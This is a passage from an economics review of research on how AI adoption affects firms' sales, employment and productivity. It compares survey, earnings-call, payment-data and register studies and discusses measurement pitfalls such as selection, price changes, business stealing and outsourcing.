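Baslandze and colleagues measured the gap between reported gains and company results in their late 2025 survey of American financial executives. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker, which is the stated gain, and how much it had changed revenue and employment. The implied gain is the change in revenue minus the change in employment. The table shows the average answers, with firms of 500 or more workers counted as large.

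| Change due to AI | Small firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2025 | Small firms, 2026 (expected) | Large firms, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated gain in output per worker | 1.7% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Revenue | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Employment | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | −0.7% |
| Implied gain (revenue minus employment) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.5% |

Baslandze and colleagues do the subtraction separately for each firm and find an average implied gain of 0.6% in 2025 and an expected 1.8% in 2026. In 2025, executives at both small and large firms therefore stated gains at least twice as large as their own revenue and employment figures implied. Both measures are executives' estimates of what AI did, not figures from audited accounts, though firms do track revenue and headcount.

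The implied gains look more like expansion than replacement. Small firms expected all of their 2026 gain to come from higher revenue. At large firms, revenue accounts for almost three-quarters of the gain and job cuts for the rest. Half of all executives wrote that AI would not replace any roles at their firm. These figures don't prove that the firms will produce more, because revenue can also rise when a firm raises its prices.

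The reasons firms gave for investing in AI suggest the same conclusion. Firms that considered new or better products a very important reason expected an implied gain in 2026 about 1.2 percentage points higher than other firms in their sector. For reaching or serving customers better, the difference was 1.1 points. The goal of cutting labor costs had no clear link to the gain in either year, and the goal of more efficient production was clearly linked to it only in the 2026 forecasts. These are correlations among fewer than 400 firms. The measure also favors reasons connected with sales, since saving on energy or materials doesn't raise revenue per worker.

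Capital deepening accounts for 15% of the implied gain, a small share compared with the computer boom of the 1990s, when capital deepening and TFP contributed about equally. The few technology companies that build data centers make the heavy investment in AI, so other firms can start using AI without a large outlay. However, they still have to learn how to earn money with it.

### Delayed revenue or optimism

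Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between stated and implied gains probably reflects delay, along with quality improvements that revenue does not yet capture. Firms first spend time on experiments and training, and revenue follows later, much as in the productivity J-curve. The researchers' main evidence is that the gains executives stated for 2025 are close to the implied gains for 2026 in all four sectors they compare, as one would expect if revenue lagged by about a year.

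The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same people. Executives who are too enthusiastic about AI would overstate its benefits in 2025 and also predict too much revenue for 2026, so the two numbers could agree even if the revenue never arrived. The gap also remains in the forecasts. Executives expected to report a gain of about 3% for 2026, but their revenue forecasts implied only 1.8%. Delay could explain that too, if the benefits keep growing and revenue keeps trailing.

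There is good reason to suspect that the reported gains are somewhat optimistic. METR's developers misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points on tasks they had just done themselves, and executives usually judge other people's work. American executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 2.3% over three years, while American employees expected only 0.9%. Baslandze and colleagues list optimism among the limitations of their survey.

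Yotzov and colleagues are more confident in executives, who have a record of forecasting their own firms' sales. In one of their survey panels, firms that expected 10 points more sales growth than others grew only about 5 points faster a year later. Such forecasts are informative but exaggerate the differences between firms. They also concern ordinary sales, which executives have had years to learn to predict.

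Executives could also be right that output has risen even if revenue never catches up, because falling prices can hide a productivity gain. Yotzov and colleagues avoid this problem in principle by asking about the volume of sales per employee. The executives they surveyed reported a gain of only 0.29% over three years, while Baslandze and colleagues calculate a gain of 0.6% from revenue for 2025 alone. The surveys differ too much in wording and coverage to compare precisely, but nothing in them suggests that price cuts are hiding a large increase in volume.

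Later accounts should help distinguish delay from optimism. If revenue is only delayed, the firms that reported the largest gains for 2025 should have faster growth in revenue per worker in 2026 and 2027 than similar firms. If those firms' executives were too optimistic, there should be little difference.

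## Do firms that adopt AI produce more, employ fewer people, or both?

Both happen, and the mix seems to have changed over time. American companies that invested in AI during the 2010s mostly expanded. Their sales and workforces grew at about the same rate, so sales per worker hardly changed. For the period since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some studies find that adopters hired more slowly than similar firms, and others find that they grew faster. Few researchers have measured both sales and employment at the same firms, and even fewer have measured the quantity sold, so it is often hard to tell expansion from replacement of workers.

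Most of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers take the change in sales or employment at firms that adopted AI and subtract the change at similar firms that did not adopt it, or had not yet done so. If sales grew by 8% at the adopters and by 5% at the others, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. The estimate is correct only if both groups would have grown equally fast without AI. Firms that are already doing well are more likely to adopt AI, so researchers spend much of their effort finding comparable firms.

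### AI before chatbots

Before chatbots, a company that wanted to use AI usually had to hire people who could build it. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) therefore measured AI investment by the share of a firm's employees with AI skills. They used 180 million job postings to find the skills that employers tend to list with machine learning, computer vision or natural language processing. They then looked for the most AI-specific of these skills in the job histories of 535 million people and linked the results to American listed companies.

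Between 2010 and 2018, a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's share of AI workers was associated with 19.5% higher sales and 18.1% higher employment. That implies a gain in sales per worker of little more than 1%, and Babina and colleagues found no clear change in either that measure or TFP. Both measures are revenue productivity, which is calculated from the money value of sales, so price cuts could be hiding a gain.

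The growth came mainly from new products. Firms that invested more in AI registered more trademarks and more product patents, but no more patents on production methods. One of the paper's examples is the drug company Moderna, which used AI in developing a COVID-19 vaccine in 65 days. AI of this kind makes it cheaper to find out what will work and what customers want, so a firm has more to sell and needs more people to make and sell it.

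Firms that invested in AI began growing faster two to three years later, and they had not been growing unusually fast beforehand. To isolate the effect of AI, Babina and colleagues also compared firms by their recruiting ties to universities strong in AI research, and found the same result. Most of the growth occurred in firms that were already large.

Hampole and colleagues also used the university comparison in their study of 2010 to 2023. They found that AI adoption raised revenue, profits, employment and measured productivity. This growth offset the losses in exposed occupations described earlier. The university comparison gave effects about 30% larger than a simple comparison of adopters with other firms. The simple comparison probably understates AI's effects because large, profitable firms adopt the most AI but usually grow more slowly than small ones.

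The effect on employment also depends on what a firm uses AI for. Hampole and colleagues cite work by Philippe Aghion and co-authors, who found that AI's effect on labor demand varies with the type of AI. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, summarize similar evidence from a survey in which France's statistical agency asked firms directly about AI. Firms that adopted AI increased both sales and employment between 2017 and 2020, and productivity gains seem to have outweighed displacement. Some uses of AI raised employment, but others lowered it, particularly the automation of administrative work. An average across all adopters can therefore show expansion even when AI is replacing labor at some of them.

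### Productivity gains and organization capital

Productivity gains have started to appear in more recent data. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) again measured AI investment by AI-skilled employment at American listed firms, this time including people who work with generative AI and AI agents. AI investment was associated with productivity growth in recent years but, consistent with the 2024 study, not in the decade before.

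Firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster had 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker from 2018 to 2024, and 7.5 points more growth in total factor productivity (TFP), or roughly one extra point a year. These figures come from *Fact of the Week* (Long 2026), a summary for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Acquisitions, offshoring, the pandemic and earlier productivity trends do not explain the difference.

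Babina, He and Jiang attribute the gains to organization capital, a form of intangible investment. It is lasting knowledge, specific to one firm, that makes the firm's production more efficient. For example, an insurer might have AI specialists turn the unwritten rules its best claims handlers follow into a system that every office uses. The system keeps its value after the specialists leave, but another insurer could not simply buy it. Babina, in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, contrasts building such knowledge with using AI only to automate individual tasks, which appears to create less value.

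The researchers used job descriptions to measure organization capital. According to Long, 58% of AI jobs involve building organization capital, compared with 31% of other jobs. The share rose from about half of AI jobs in 2010 to nearly two-thirds in 2024, but stayed near one-third for other jobs. The productivity gains came from the AI jobs that build organization capital, and were largest at firms that started with little of it.

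The gains took years to appear partly because firms have to work out where AI is useful before they can reorganize around it, and many seem to miss opportunities. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, researchers told some of the firms how others had reorganized their production around AI. Those firms found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, many of them in product development.

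The gain of 6.2 points in sales per worker could come from faster growth in sales or slower growth in headcount. The TFP estimate is weak evidence against the possibility that the firms mainly cut staff and kept their equipment. Doing so would have left more capital per worker and raised labor productivity by more than TFP, but TFP rose by more. If capital's share of income is 0.3, capital per worker grew about 4 points less at the firms that invested more in AI. The evidence is weak because the gap between the two estimates is small and may partly reflect differences in how the researchers measured output for each.

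### Listed firms before and after ChatGPT

Rice and Guerrini, economists at the Central Bank of Ireland and the European Central Bank, report sales and employment separately for the same firms, before and after ChatGPT. They identify AI use from earnings calls, in which managers of listed companies discuss results with investors every quarter. They searched 340,361 transcripts from 2010 to 2025 for sentences that mention AI, then used a language model to classify whether each sentence described the company itself using or investing in AI. A remark by the freight company XPO that it had deployed AI models to improve the flow of goods counted, while another company's remark that AI was on everyone's mind did not. The model's classifications matched those of human readers for 87% of 500 test sentences.

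Rice and Guerrini counted a firm as an adopter once it had described its own use of AI in two consecutive quarters. Of the 13,331 firms in the data, 2,756 did so. Adopters were larger than the other firms and had been growing faster, so a direct comparison would have been misleading. The researchers instead matched 1,296 adopters to firms in the same sector that never adopted AI and had similar size, profit margins, debt and past growth. They compared the two groups over the three years after adoption.

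Across all years, adoption lowered employment growth by about 1 percentage point a year and revenue growth by 1.1 points, and revenue per employee barely changed. Splitting the results at the end of 2022 changes the pattern. The table shows annual growth at adopters minus annual growth at the matched firms, in percentage points, with the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, in brackets. An estimate is usually considered statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

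| | Before late 2022 | From late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | −1.75 (0.70) | +0.73 (0.84) |
| Employment growth | −0.34 (0.42) | −0.69 (0.30) |
| Growth in revenue per employee | −1.44 (0.64) | +1.59 (0.87) |

Three of the six estimates are statistically significant: the slower growth in revenue and in revenue per employee before late 2022, and the slower growth in employment since. The recent improvement in revenue per employee falls just short of significance, and the recent figure for revenue could easily be due to chance.

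If a company would have expanded its workforce by 3% a year without AI, the recent estimate implies growth of 2.3% instead. A difference of that size is easy to miss within a single firm, which may be one reason nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment or productivity.

### Is it labor substitution?

Rice and Guerrini interpret the years before ChatGPT as the early part of a productivity J-curve, in which firms paid for AI and lost some revenue without cutting staff. They describe the years since as the start of labor substitution. The slower hiring since 2022 is probably not due to chance, but it is much less certain that the slowdown was new.

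The employment estimate went from −0.34 to −0.69, a change of 0.35 points. If the two estimates are independent, that change has a standard error of about 0.5, so it could easily be noise. By the same calculation, revenue growth changed by 2.5 points and revenue per employee by 3.0 points, each with a standard error of 1.1. The break after late 2022 is therefore clearer in revenue than in employment, and hiring may have been slow all along. The estimates are not fully independent, since many of the same firms contribute to both periods, but their correlation would have to exceed 0.9 to make the change in employment significant.

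In the identity, slower employment growth contributes about 0.7 points to the recent gain in revenue per employee, and faster revenue growth contributes another 0.7. Taken at face value, the gain is about half replacement and half expansion. But the true effect on revenue growth could plausibly be anywhere from −0.9 to +2.4 points. At the bottom of that range, adopters would have lost revenue and workers at a similar rate and become no more productive. At zero, the gain would have come entirely from needing fewer people. At the top, most of it would have come from higher sales.

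Time since adoption complicates the comparison further. The results before late 2022 come only from early adopters. The later results combine some of those firms, in their third or fourth year of using AI, with firms in their first years of using it. Revenue may have recovered because generative AI is more useful than earlier AI, or because the early adopters had finished reorganizing.

Other events could also have slowed hiring. Interest rates rose sharply from 2022, and technology companies cut costs after a period of heavy recruitment. Rice and Guerrini partly tested this by excluding American technology firms. Over the whole period, employment growth was still significantly lower at the remaining adopters than at their matches, by 0.8 points, but the effect on revenue was no longer significant. This makes it less likely that a slump in one sector explains the slower hiring, but the check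 does not isolate the years since ChatGPT. A firm might also have announced AI projects as part of a restructuring it would have carried out anyway.

Firm size offers another clue. Employment growth fell by 1.9 points a year at medium-sized adopters, but the declines at small and large ones were not significant. ("Small" is relative here, since every firm in the study has a stock market listing.)

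Firms' descriptions of how they use AI offer some support for substitution. In 2015, 80% of the companies that described using AI mentioned only products and features for customers. By the end of 2025, about 20% mentioned only internal uses, such as back-office tools, and 46% mentioned both. The French evidence on administrative automation suggests that internal tools are more likely to take over employees' tasks.

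Labor substitution is thus a plausible interpretation of the numbers, but not an established one. To show that AI replaced workers, Rice and Guerrini would need price data as well as revenue data, and a revenue estimate precise enough to rule out both a loss and a large gain.

### Firms that pay for AI tools

Managers may talk about AI on earnings calls more than they use it, a weakness that payment records avoid. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses payment data from Ramp, an American company that provides business cards and bill payment. It matches firms' payments to AI suppliers with their monthly headcounts from Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data from online professional profiles. The sample covers 21,559 firms from January 2021 to February 2026.

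Kharazian and colleagues count a firm as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI. They split the adopters by how much they spent on AI per employee at the start. The top third averaged about $34 a month, and the other two-thirds about $3, less than the price of a typical chatbot subscription. They compared each group with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later would, with similar spending per employee. Firms that never adopted AI were a poor comparison because they had been growing more slowly all along.

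Over the two years after adoption, headcount at the heavy spenders was 10.2% higher on average than at the comparison firms. The gap was small at first but reached about 32% after 18 months. Entry-level headcount rose by 12%, and sales, administration, engineering and customer service all gained staff. Employment at the light spenders did not change significantly.

The heavy spenders were unusual firms. They averaged 27 employees, nearly two-thirds were in information, finance or professional services, and the typical one was already growing by about 9% a year. Their headcount differed significantly from the comparison firms' in three of the eleven months checked before adoption. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire people at the same time, without one causing the other.

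The researchers sorted firms by their AI spending in the first three months divided by their headcount before adoption, which could also exaggerate the effect. A firm that was hiring quickly would buy more subscriptions, and so look like a heavy spender partly because it was growing. This can't directly explain much of the gap, which was only about 2% after three months, but firms that grow quickly in one quarter often continue to do so.

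Two of the three authors work at Ramp and the third at Revelio Labs. Ramp has a commercial interest in its customers' spending and growth, so researchers with no such interest should confirm the results. The authors do openly report the problems with their comparison, including the months that failed the check. Their results make it unlikely that these firms have used AI to shrink their workforce overall. The study tracked headcount, not sales, so it doesn't show how much more the firms produced.

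Headcount can also miss the replacement of freelancers. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied Ramp customers that used online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, before ChatGPT appeared. More than half of the firms that paid for work on these marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later. The marketplaces' share of all spending in the data fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

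To link the two changes, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had relied on them less. The heaviest users of freelancers cut freelance spending the most and raised AI spending the most. For every dollar they cut from freelance spending, they spent about 3 cents more on AI. In the next group, the figure was 30 cents. Stevens thinks the true figure is somewhere between the two.

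Both figures probably overstate the saving. They leave out the cost of AI from other suppliers, including Google and Microsoft, and of employees who set up and run the AI. Some of the fall in freelance spending would have happened without AI. A firm that spends an unusually large part of its budget on freelancers in one quarter is often in the middle of a project, and its spending tends to drop when the project ends. Stevens acknowledges a possible problem in that the heaviest users' spending was already changing before ChatGPT was released.

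Still, the study shows why employment and sales per worker can be misleading. Suppose a firm with ten employees replaces $50,000 of freelance work with $5,000 of AI and sells as much as before. AI has replaced labor, but headcount and sales per employee haven't changed. Only value added per employee rises, because the firm buys less from outside. Stevens's findings are therefore compatible with hiring at other Ramp customers, or even at the same ones, which could use what they save on freelancers to hire staff.

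### Small firms in Denmark and China

Danish data avoid the problem of an unusual customer base. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used an official survey to identify firms that first used AI in 2023. They followed these firms month by month in a register that covers every wage payment in the country. Because adopters were larger and had more workers in occupations exposed to AI, the researchers compared how far adopters and non-adopters had each departed from their own earlier employment trends.

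Relative to non-adopters, adopters were 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The whole shortfall came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. The gap was 25% in occupations exposed to AI and 7% in others, as one would expect if AI was doing some of the work. Wages did not change.

The size of the effect is surprising given how little AI most firms used in 2023. Part of it may come from the timing of adoption. If small firms tend to take up new technology during a growth spurt, they will fall below their earlier trend once the spurt ends, with or without AI. Comparing them with non-adopters corrects for this only if the non-adopters were going through similar spurts. The effect's concentration in exposed occupations is harder to explain by timing, so it is stronger evidence for replacement. Without sales data,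 though, one can't tell whether the firms maintained their output with fewer people or grew less.

By contrast, generative AI raised sales for small sellers on a large Chinese e-commerce platform. In 2024 the platform built the AI into the software that sellers use to run their shops. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, matched adopters to similar sellers, focusing on those with annual sales below 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6% and orders by 47.0%.

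These figures separate quantity from price better than the other studies' figures do. If orders rise by 47.0% and sales by 51.6%, the average order is worth only about 3% more, so nearly all the growth comes from more orders. The sellers wrote more product descriptions, updated their listings more often and reached more customers. The smallest firms gained the most relative to their size.

AI also reduced the staff time each order required. With 47% more orders, total staff time would fall only if time per order fell by more than 32%. If the reduction was smaller, these shops needed more labor overall, even though AI had taken over some of the work in each order.

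Demand may explain much of the contrast with Denmark. A small online shop on a huge platform sells to a tiny part of the market, so better listings can bring in many new customers. A local accounting firm has fewer customers to win, and if AI speeds up its work, it may leave a vacancy unfilled. The Chinese platform also supplied ready-made tools based on its own sales data, so sellers had much less work to do to find uses for AI.

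### The results side by side

The table groups the studies by what happened to sales and employment. It includes the software firms from Chen and Stratton, discussed earlier. The percentages cannot be compared across rows because the studies define adoption differently and cover different lengths of time.

| Pattern | Study | Sales or output | Employment | Sales per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
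| Expansion without higher productivity | Babina and colleagues (2024), American listed firms, 2010–2018 | Up 19.5% | Up 18.1% | No clear change |
| Expansion with higher productivity | Hampole and colleagues, American firms, 2010–2023 | Up | Up | Measured productivity up |
| Expansion in the quantity sold | Barwick and colleagues, small Chinese online sellers | Sales up 51.6%, orders up 47.0% | Less staff time per order, total unclear | — |
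| More employees | Kharazian and colleagues, heavy AI spenders | — | Up 10.2% | — |
| Higher productivity from an unclear source | Babina and colleagues (2026), American listed firms, 2018–2024 | Unclear | Unclear | 6.2 points more growth over six years |
| Lower sales without fewer employees | Rice and Guerrini, listed firms before late 2022 | 1.75 points less growth a year | No significant change | 1.44 points less growth a year |
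| Slower hiring without a clear change in sales | Rice and Guerrini, listed firms from late 2022 | No significant change | 0.69 points less growth a year | 1.59 points more growth a year, not quite significant |
| Slower hiring | Bonin and colleagues, Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 | — | 11% below trend relative to non-adopters | — |
| Less freelance work | Stevens, Ramp customers that used freelancers | — | Freelance spending down | — |
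| No clear effect on either | Chen and Stratton, 718 firms that develop software | No clear rise in finished work | Hardly any change | — |

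## When does growth at adopting firms not mean more output overall?

When a firm grows after adopting AI, that growth may add nothing to total output. The firm might have grown without AI, raised its prices or taken customers from a rival. Researchers can also misjudge which firms use AI, or overlook work that has moved to outside suppliers. These errors can make AI's contribution look larger or smaller than it is, and they don't necessarily cancel out.

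### Which firms count as adopters?

For two years, surveys of American workers found that 35% to 40% used AI on the job, while the main survey of firms, run by the Census Bureau, found adoption of only 5% to 7%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of this gap to the wording of the firm survey, which asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. A factory that used AI only to write advertisements or keep its accounts could truthfully answer no.

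The comparable European survey covers AI use for any business purpose. Of the European firms that use AI, 21% use it in production and 35% in marketing or sales. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its wording to "any of its business functions", and the American adoption rate rose from about 10% to 17%. The new rate may still be too low, because if American firms followed the European pattern, a rate of 10% in production would imply about 45% for all purposes. The St. Louis Fed suspects that firms report more AI use when a survey lists specific technologies, as the European one does.

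Firm size explains much of the remaining gap between the rates of AI use measured among workers and among firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but provide only 27% of jobs, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). A survey that counts every firm equally therefore mostly reflects small businesses, while most workers in a survey are employed by larger firms, which use more AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

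The 32% is lower than the 41% of workers who reported using generative AI at work, although it should be higher because it includes everyone at a firm that uses any AI. Some employees use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it, and some of the people who answer for firms may not know about this use.

Surveys of executives show much higher AI adoption rates, partly because they include more large firms. John Haltiwanger, an economist behind the Census study, says in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that the Census data show rates of 50% to 70% for larger firms in the industries that use AI most.

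Other researchers avoid surveys. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) counts the customers that pay for AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score the annual reports of large American companies. The law forbids materially misleading statements in these reports. FedEx scored 4 out of 5 for 2024 because it used AI to improve its operations, while Best Buy scored 2 for training employees to help customers with AI products.

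| What the figure counts | Date | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, in producing goods or services | October 2025 | 10% | St. Louis Fed |
| Firms, in any business function | Winter 2025–26 | 18% | Bonney and colleagues |
| S&P 500 companies, in production or more deeply | 2025 | 21% | Yu and colleagues |
| Firms, in any business function, weighted by employment | Winter 2025–26 | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
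| Workers, generative AI | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Ramp customers that pay for AI | Spring 2026 | 50% | Ramp |
| Firms in an executive survey, weighted by employment | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |

Unrecorded use makes AI's effect look too small. Suppose a third of firms use AI but a survey records only 10% of firms as users. About a quarter of the firms recorded as non-users actually use it. If AI raises sales by 8% at every firm that uses it, comparing recorded users with recorded non-users shows a gain of only about 6%.

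Measures that capture only the most committed AI users, such as job postings, may produce results that don't apply to ordinary firms. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that 1% of hiring firms placed almost 90% of AI-related postings in 2025. Postings also don't capture firms that buy AI without hiring anyone to work on it. Capital spending is also a poor guide to AI use, since most companies rent their AI.

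Combining several measures of AI use helps, but comparing adopters with their competitors requires correctly identifying which firms use AI. Agreement between industry averages doesn't show that the measures do this. Yu and colleagues' scores, averaged by industry, have a correlation of 0.76 with the Census survey and 0.87 with Ramp's data for 2025. Two measures that agree that software companies use more AI than utilities can still disagree about which software companies use it.

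The type of use also matters. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that had deployed AI in more business functions tended to have falling employment, while workers' own use of AI had no such link once they controlled for deployment. A study that combines the two kinds of use could find no effect on jobs even if one kind replaces labor. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reviewed 44 studies of AI in firms and found that only four recorded what the AI was for. He recommends recording each application separately, because the same firm may use one to cut costs and another to attract customers.

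Researchers who can't observe adoption often use AI exposure instead, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. Exposure is a poor substitute, because in German data it alone explains only 14% of the differences in AI use between occupations (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Exposure*).

Logs of real conversations with AI are closer to actual use, but they overrepresent some workers. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude but 3.4% of American employment. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) estimated AI's effect on employment using logs from consumers and then from business customers. The sign of the estimate reversed, although they changed nothing else.

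### Would the adopters have grown anyway?

Ramp reports that the companies investing most in AI have more than doubled their revenue since ChatGPT appeared, while those that spend nothing on it have grown by 15%. AI is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because growing companies have more money to spend on it. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) provides evidence of such selection among American listed companies, where those with higher revenue per employee were somewhat more likely to adopt the business version of ChatGPT the following year.

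Selection usually exaggerates AI's benefits, but it can also hide them, for example when large, slow-growing firms adopt the most AI. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee. They suggest that AI may appeal most to firms outside the technology sector whose workers were already less productive.

Profit margins did vary with AI adoption. Technology companies that had not adopted AI had an average profit margin of 14.4%, compared with 12.4% for those that used it in particular products and 17.4% for those that had integrated it deeply. This resembles a J-curve in profits, but each average covers a different group of companies, not the same companies at different stages of adoption. The deep adopters include Meta and most of the other technology giants, which were highly profitable before generative AI.

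Researchers have three main ways to correct for selection. One is matching, which compares each adopter with a similar firm that did not adopt AI. It works only if the data capture every important difference between the two. For example, if a new chief executive buys AI and also opens ten branches, matching will attribute the branches' sales to AI.

Difference-in-differences, which most studies in the previous section use, removes lasting differences in firms' levels of sales or employment, even when researchers can't observe their causes. But it doesn't remove differences in growth that existed before adoption. If adopters were already growing 3 percentage points faster than other firms, an estimated effect of 3 points means AI added nothing. Researchers can check for this by comparing the two groups' growth in the years before adoption, but the check won't detect something that happens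 at the same time as adoption, such as winning a large contract.

An instrumental variable must make a firm more likely to adopt AI and affect its sales in no other way. The studies of AI hiring described earlier used firms' recruiting ties to particular universities. Suppose such ties make firms 20 percentage points more likely to adopt AI and raise their average sales by 1%. If the ties affect sales only through AI adoption, adoption must have raised sales by 5% at the fifth of firms that adopted because of them. But if half of the extra sales came from hiring better engineers in general, the true effect is only 2.5%. Small violations of the second requirement can therefore cause large errors. The estimate also applies only to firms whose decision to adopt depended on the ties.

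None of the three methods shows what AI will do at firms that have yet to adopt it. According to an analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, today's users are still early adopters, and firms that expect the largest benefits have the most reason to adopt first.

### How prices distort productivity

Most company data record revenue, which is quantity multiplied by price. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units and sell them for $1.00 each. With AI, the same workers make 120 units, and the firm lowers its price by 15% to sell them all. Its revenue rises from $100 to 120 × $0.85 = $102. Physical productivity (units per worker) has risen by 20%, but revenue productivity (revenue per worker) has risen by only 2%. If the price had fallen by 20%, revenue would have dropped to $96, and AI would seem to have made the workers less productive.

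A second firm uses AI to identify customers who will pay more. It still makes 100 units with 100 workers but raises its average price from $1 to $1.10. Its revenue productivity rises by 10%, although it produces no more than before.

An industry price index corrects for the average change in prices, but not for differences in price changes between firms. If the index falls by 3%, output per worker appears to have risen by 5% at the first firm and 13% at the second, even though the second firm produced no more.

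The remedy is to collect each firm's own prices or count what it sells, as the Chinese study did with orders. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, had prices for some of the French manufacturers in their study of industrial robots. They calculated revenue TFP from sales as

growth of revenue TFP = growth of sales − a × growth of hours − b × growth of purchased materials − (1 − a − b) × growth of capital

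Here a and b are the shares of revenue spent on wages and purchased materials. Subtracting the growth of the firm's prices gives physical TFP, at least if adopters and other firms pay similar prices for their materials.

Among 6,614 exporters, robot adopters' export prices fell by 1% to 5.7% relative to other firms' prices, depending on how the researchers weighted the firms. Only the 5.7% estimate, which gives more weight to firms with more employees, is statistically significant. There is therefore no sign that higher prices made adopters look more productive. With the same weighting, their revenue TFP fell by 1.1%, which could be due to chance. If their other prices fell as much as their export prices, their physical TFP rose by about 4.6%.

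### Growth at a rival's expense

The French study is also the clearest example of what economists call business stealing, where a firm grows by taking customers from its rivals. Only 598 of the study's 55,390 manufacturers bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms provided about 20% of manufacturing jobs. Their value added grew by about 20% more than that of comparable firms, and their hours worked grew by 10.9% more. Robots seem to have led to expansion if we look only at these firms.

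Acemoglu and colleagues then examined the adopters' competitors. They calculated how much of each firm's business was in product markets where robot adopters also sold, and compared firms in the same main industry that faced more or less of this competition. A 10-percentage-point increase in robot adoption by competitors, weighted by their sales, was associated with a 2.5% fall in a firm's employment.

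Across the industry, a 20-percentage-point increase in adoption was associated with a 3.2% fall in employment. Job growth at adopters added 0.7 percentage points, but job losses at their competitors subtracted 3.9. Acemoglu told MIT News that the result is comparable to earlier findings for the United States, where each additional robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs.

Comparing adopters with their rivals counts business stealing twice. Suppose two firms each sell 100 units, and one adopts AI and takes 10 customers from the other. The adopter now sells 110 units and its rival sells 90. Difference-in-differences shows a gain of 20 percentage points, half from the adopter's growth and half from the rival's decline, but the two firms together still sell 200 units. Matching makes the distortion worse if it pairs the adopter with its closest competitor.

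The evidence for lower employment in the French study is reasonably strong, though not conclusive. The study has no instrument for robot adoption, so selection could still affect the results. An earlier draft by Acemoglu and colleagues compared whole industries and found a fall in employment about half as large, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Neither version includes jobs that cheaper goods may have created in other industries. But the data also leave out competitors that closed, since they cover only firms that survived the whole period.

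The change in output is much less certain. A 10-point increase in competitors' robot adoption was associated with a 2.1% fall in a firm's value added, but the standard error was 1.6 points. Applying the employment calculation to value added gives an industry-wide loss of roughly 2%, with a plausible range from a loss of about 7% to a gain of 3%. Value added is also measured in money, so falling prices could hide an increase in quantity. The study therefore shows that growth at adopting firms can coincide with fewer jobs in the industry, but it doesn't establish whether the industry produced less.

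Firm averages can be similarly misleading about the labor share, which rose at the average French manufacturer but fell by 0.93 percentage points in manufacturing as a whole. Most of the difference arose because robot adopters were large and paid a declining share of their value added to workers.

AI could also shift customers between firms, though which firms gain may change over time. In the model in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), new and smaller adopters take market share from established companies once AI is widespread. Some of the growth that researchers find at small adopters may therefore be business taken from larger firms.

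An adopter that takes customers from a rival can still benefit the economy if the workers and materials it saves go to other productive uses. Competitors may also learn from the adopter, in which case comparing the two would understate AI's total effect.

### When work moves outside the firm

A firm's accounts can change simply because someone else now does part of its work. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sells $100 of output. It moves the work of 20 employees to a contractor, which hires 20 people to do it. The firm's sales per employee rise from $1.00 to $1.25, and it seems to have replaced a fifth of its labor, even though 100 people still produce the same output.

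Value added avoids the false productivity gain. After subtracting the contractor's bill, the firm has $80 of value added and 80 employees, so value added per employee is still $1.00. AI subscriptions also need to be subtracted because they are purchased inputs, as in the earlier example of the firm that rented its AI. But value added doesn't show whether total labor has changed. Researchers also need the contractor's hours, or they will mistake outsourcing for replacement by AI and overlook cases like the Ramp customers that stopped using freelancers.

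Studies that follow established employers also miss people who start businesses alone. Haltiwanger told the Richmond Fed that applications to start American businesses that are likely to have no employees have increased dramatically. He suspects that AI can do enough of the support work that their founders can manage without staff. If a designer leaves an agency and serves the same clients alone, a study of employers would record the agency's loss of sales and an employee but not the designer's new business, even though the clients may receive just as much design work.

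### A better study design

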